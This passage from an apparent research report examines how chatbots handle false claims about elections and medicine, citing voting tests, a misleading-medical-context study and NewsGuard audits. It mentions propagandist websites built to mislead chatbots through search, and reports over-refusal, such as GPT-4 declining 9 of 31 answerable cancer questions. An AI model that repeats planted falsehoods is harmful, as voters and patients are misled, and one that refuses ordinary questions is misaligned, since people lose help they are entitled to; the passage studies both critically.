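The models in the voting test mostly resisted leading questions. They rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%. Most of the rest were ambiguous. The models did best on well-known claims about past election fraud, which journalists have checked many times, so they might do worse on a new or local rumor. The researchers also asked each question in a fresh conversation, so the test did not cover users who keep insisting on a false claim.

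Some of the ambiguous answers may have been reasonable. Five of the six models failed to reject a claim about the illegal collection of ballots in North Carolina, but a flat denial would have been wrong, because officials there found such a scheme in a 2018 congressional race and ordered a new election.

False medical information in the prompt seems harder for models to resist. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), researchers added misleading text to medical questions with known answers. Clinicians reviewed responses from three strong models on 89 of the questions. They placed 38.2% of the responses in the worst category of harm and judged another 46.1% to be wrong with low or moderate potential for harm. The added text was meant to mislead, so these rates do not apply to ordinary questions. But a patient who pastes in a false claim from a website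 could create a similar prompt by accident, and so could a search tool.

### Falsehoods that search brings in

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares results from August 2024 and August 2025. The last two rows of the table follow from the published figures, assuming every other response rejected the false claim.

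| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the false claim, as a share of answers | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that once declined to answer or cited their training cutoff now search the web and sometimes rely on untrustworthy sites, including some that propagandists set up to mislead them. The company emphasizes that false answers nearly doubled. Correct answers also rose, from about half to almost two-thirds. If the chatbots had answered every question in 2025 with the same error rate as their 2024 answers, they would have repeated the false claim 26% of the time. About half of the 17-point rise therefore came from answering more questions, and the rest from a larger share of wrong answers. This split is uncertain because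 the questions that chatbots used to decline may have been the hardest.

The audits also cannot show that search caused the change, because the developers changed their models during the same year and NewsGuard did not test the chatbots with search switched off. The monthly results vary widely too. Chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), a month before the 35% result, and just over 28% of the time by January 2026, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The January audit used only ten false claims, so a few difficult ones could change the average considerably.

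Other results suggest that search brings in fewer falsehoods when good sources are easy to find. De la Fuente and colleagues found no sign that anyone had manipulated the sources cited in their voting test, and 60% of citations for ordinary questions were to government websites. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots rejected false stories about three-quarters of the time. The cancer experiment is better evidence of the danger because it used the same models throughout, and they still often made errors when relying on Google results for poorly covered subjects.

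### What refusal training can do

A question about a voter registration deadline contains no sign of harm, so refusal training doesn't teach a model to decline it. A developer could train a model to refuse all questions about voting or medicine, but the model would then turn away everyone it could have helped. Even with pages from the official cancer site, GPT-4 declined 9 of the 31 questions that the site covered.

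Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of the question, so it could in principle catch dangerous errors, but only if the grader can detect that the answer is false. A grader that learned the old Arizona deadline from the same kind of text as the model would give the wrong answer full marks for safety and helpfulness.

Developers can use similar training to teach a model to admit ignorance or refer people to a better source. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers are right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and this training can build on that ability. ChatGPT already refers people elsewhere when it obviously lacks the information. When States United asked for the nearest polling place, which depends on the user's address, ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its responses,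 compared with 33.6% for other voting questions.

Outdated facts are harder to handle this way because the model shows no uncertainty about them. It could still learn which subjects change often, such as election rules and drug approvals, and refer people to an official source when those subjects come up. The model might still give a voter an old deadline, but the voter would probably find the new one by following the link.
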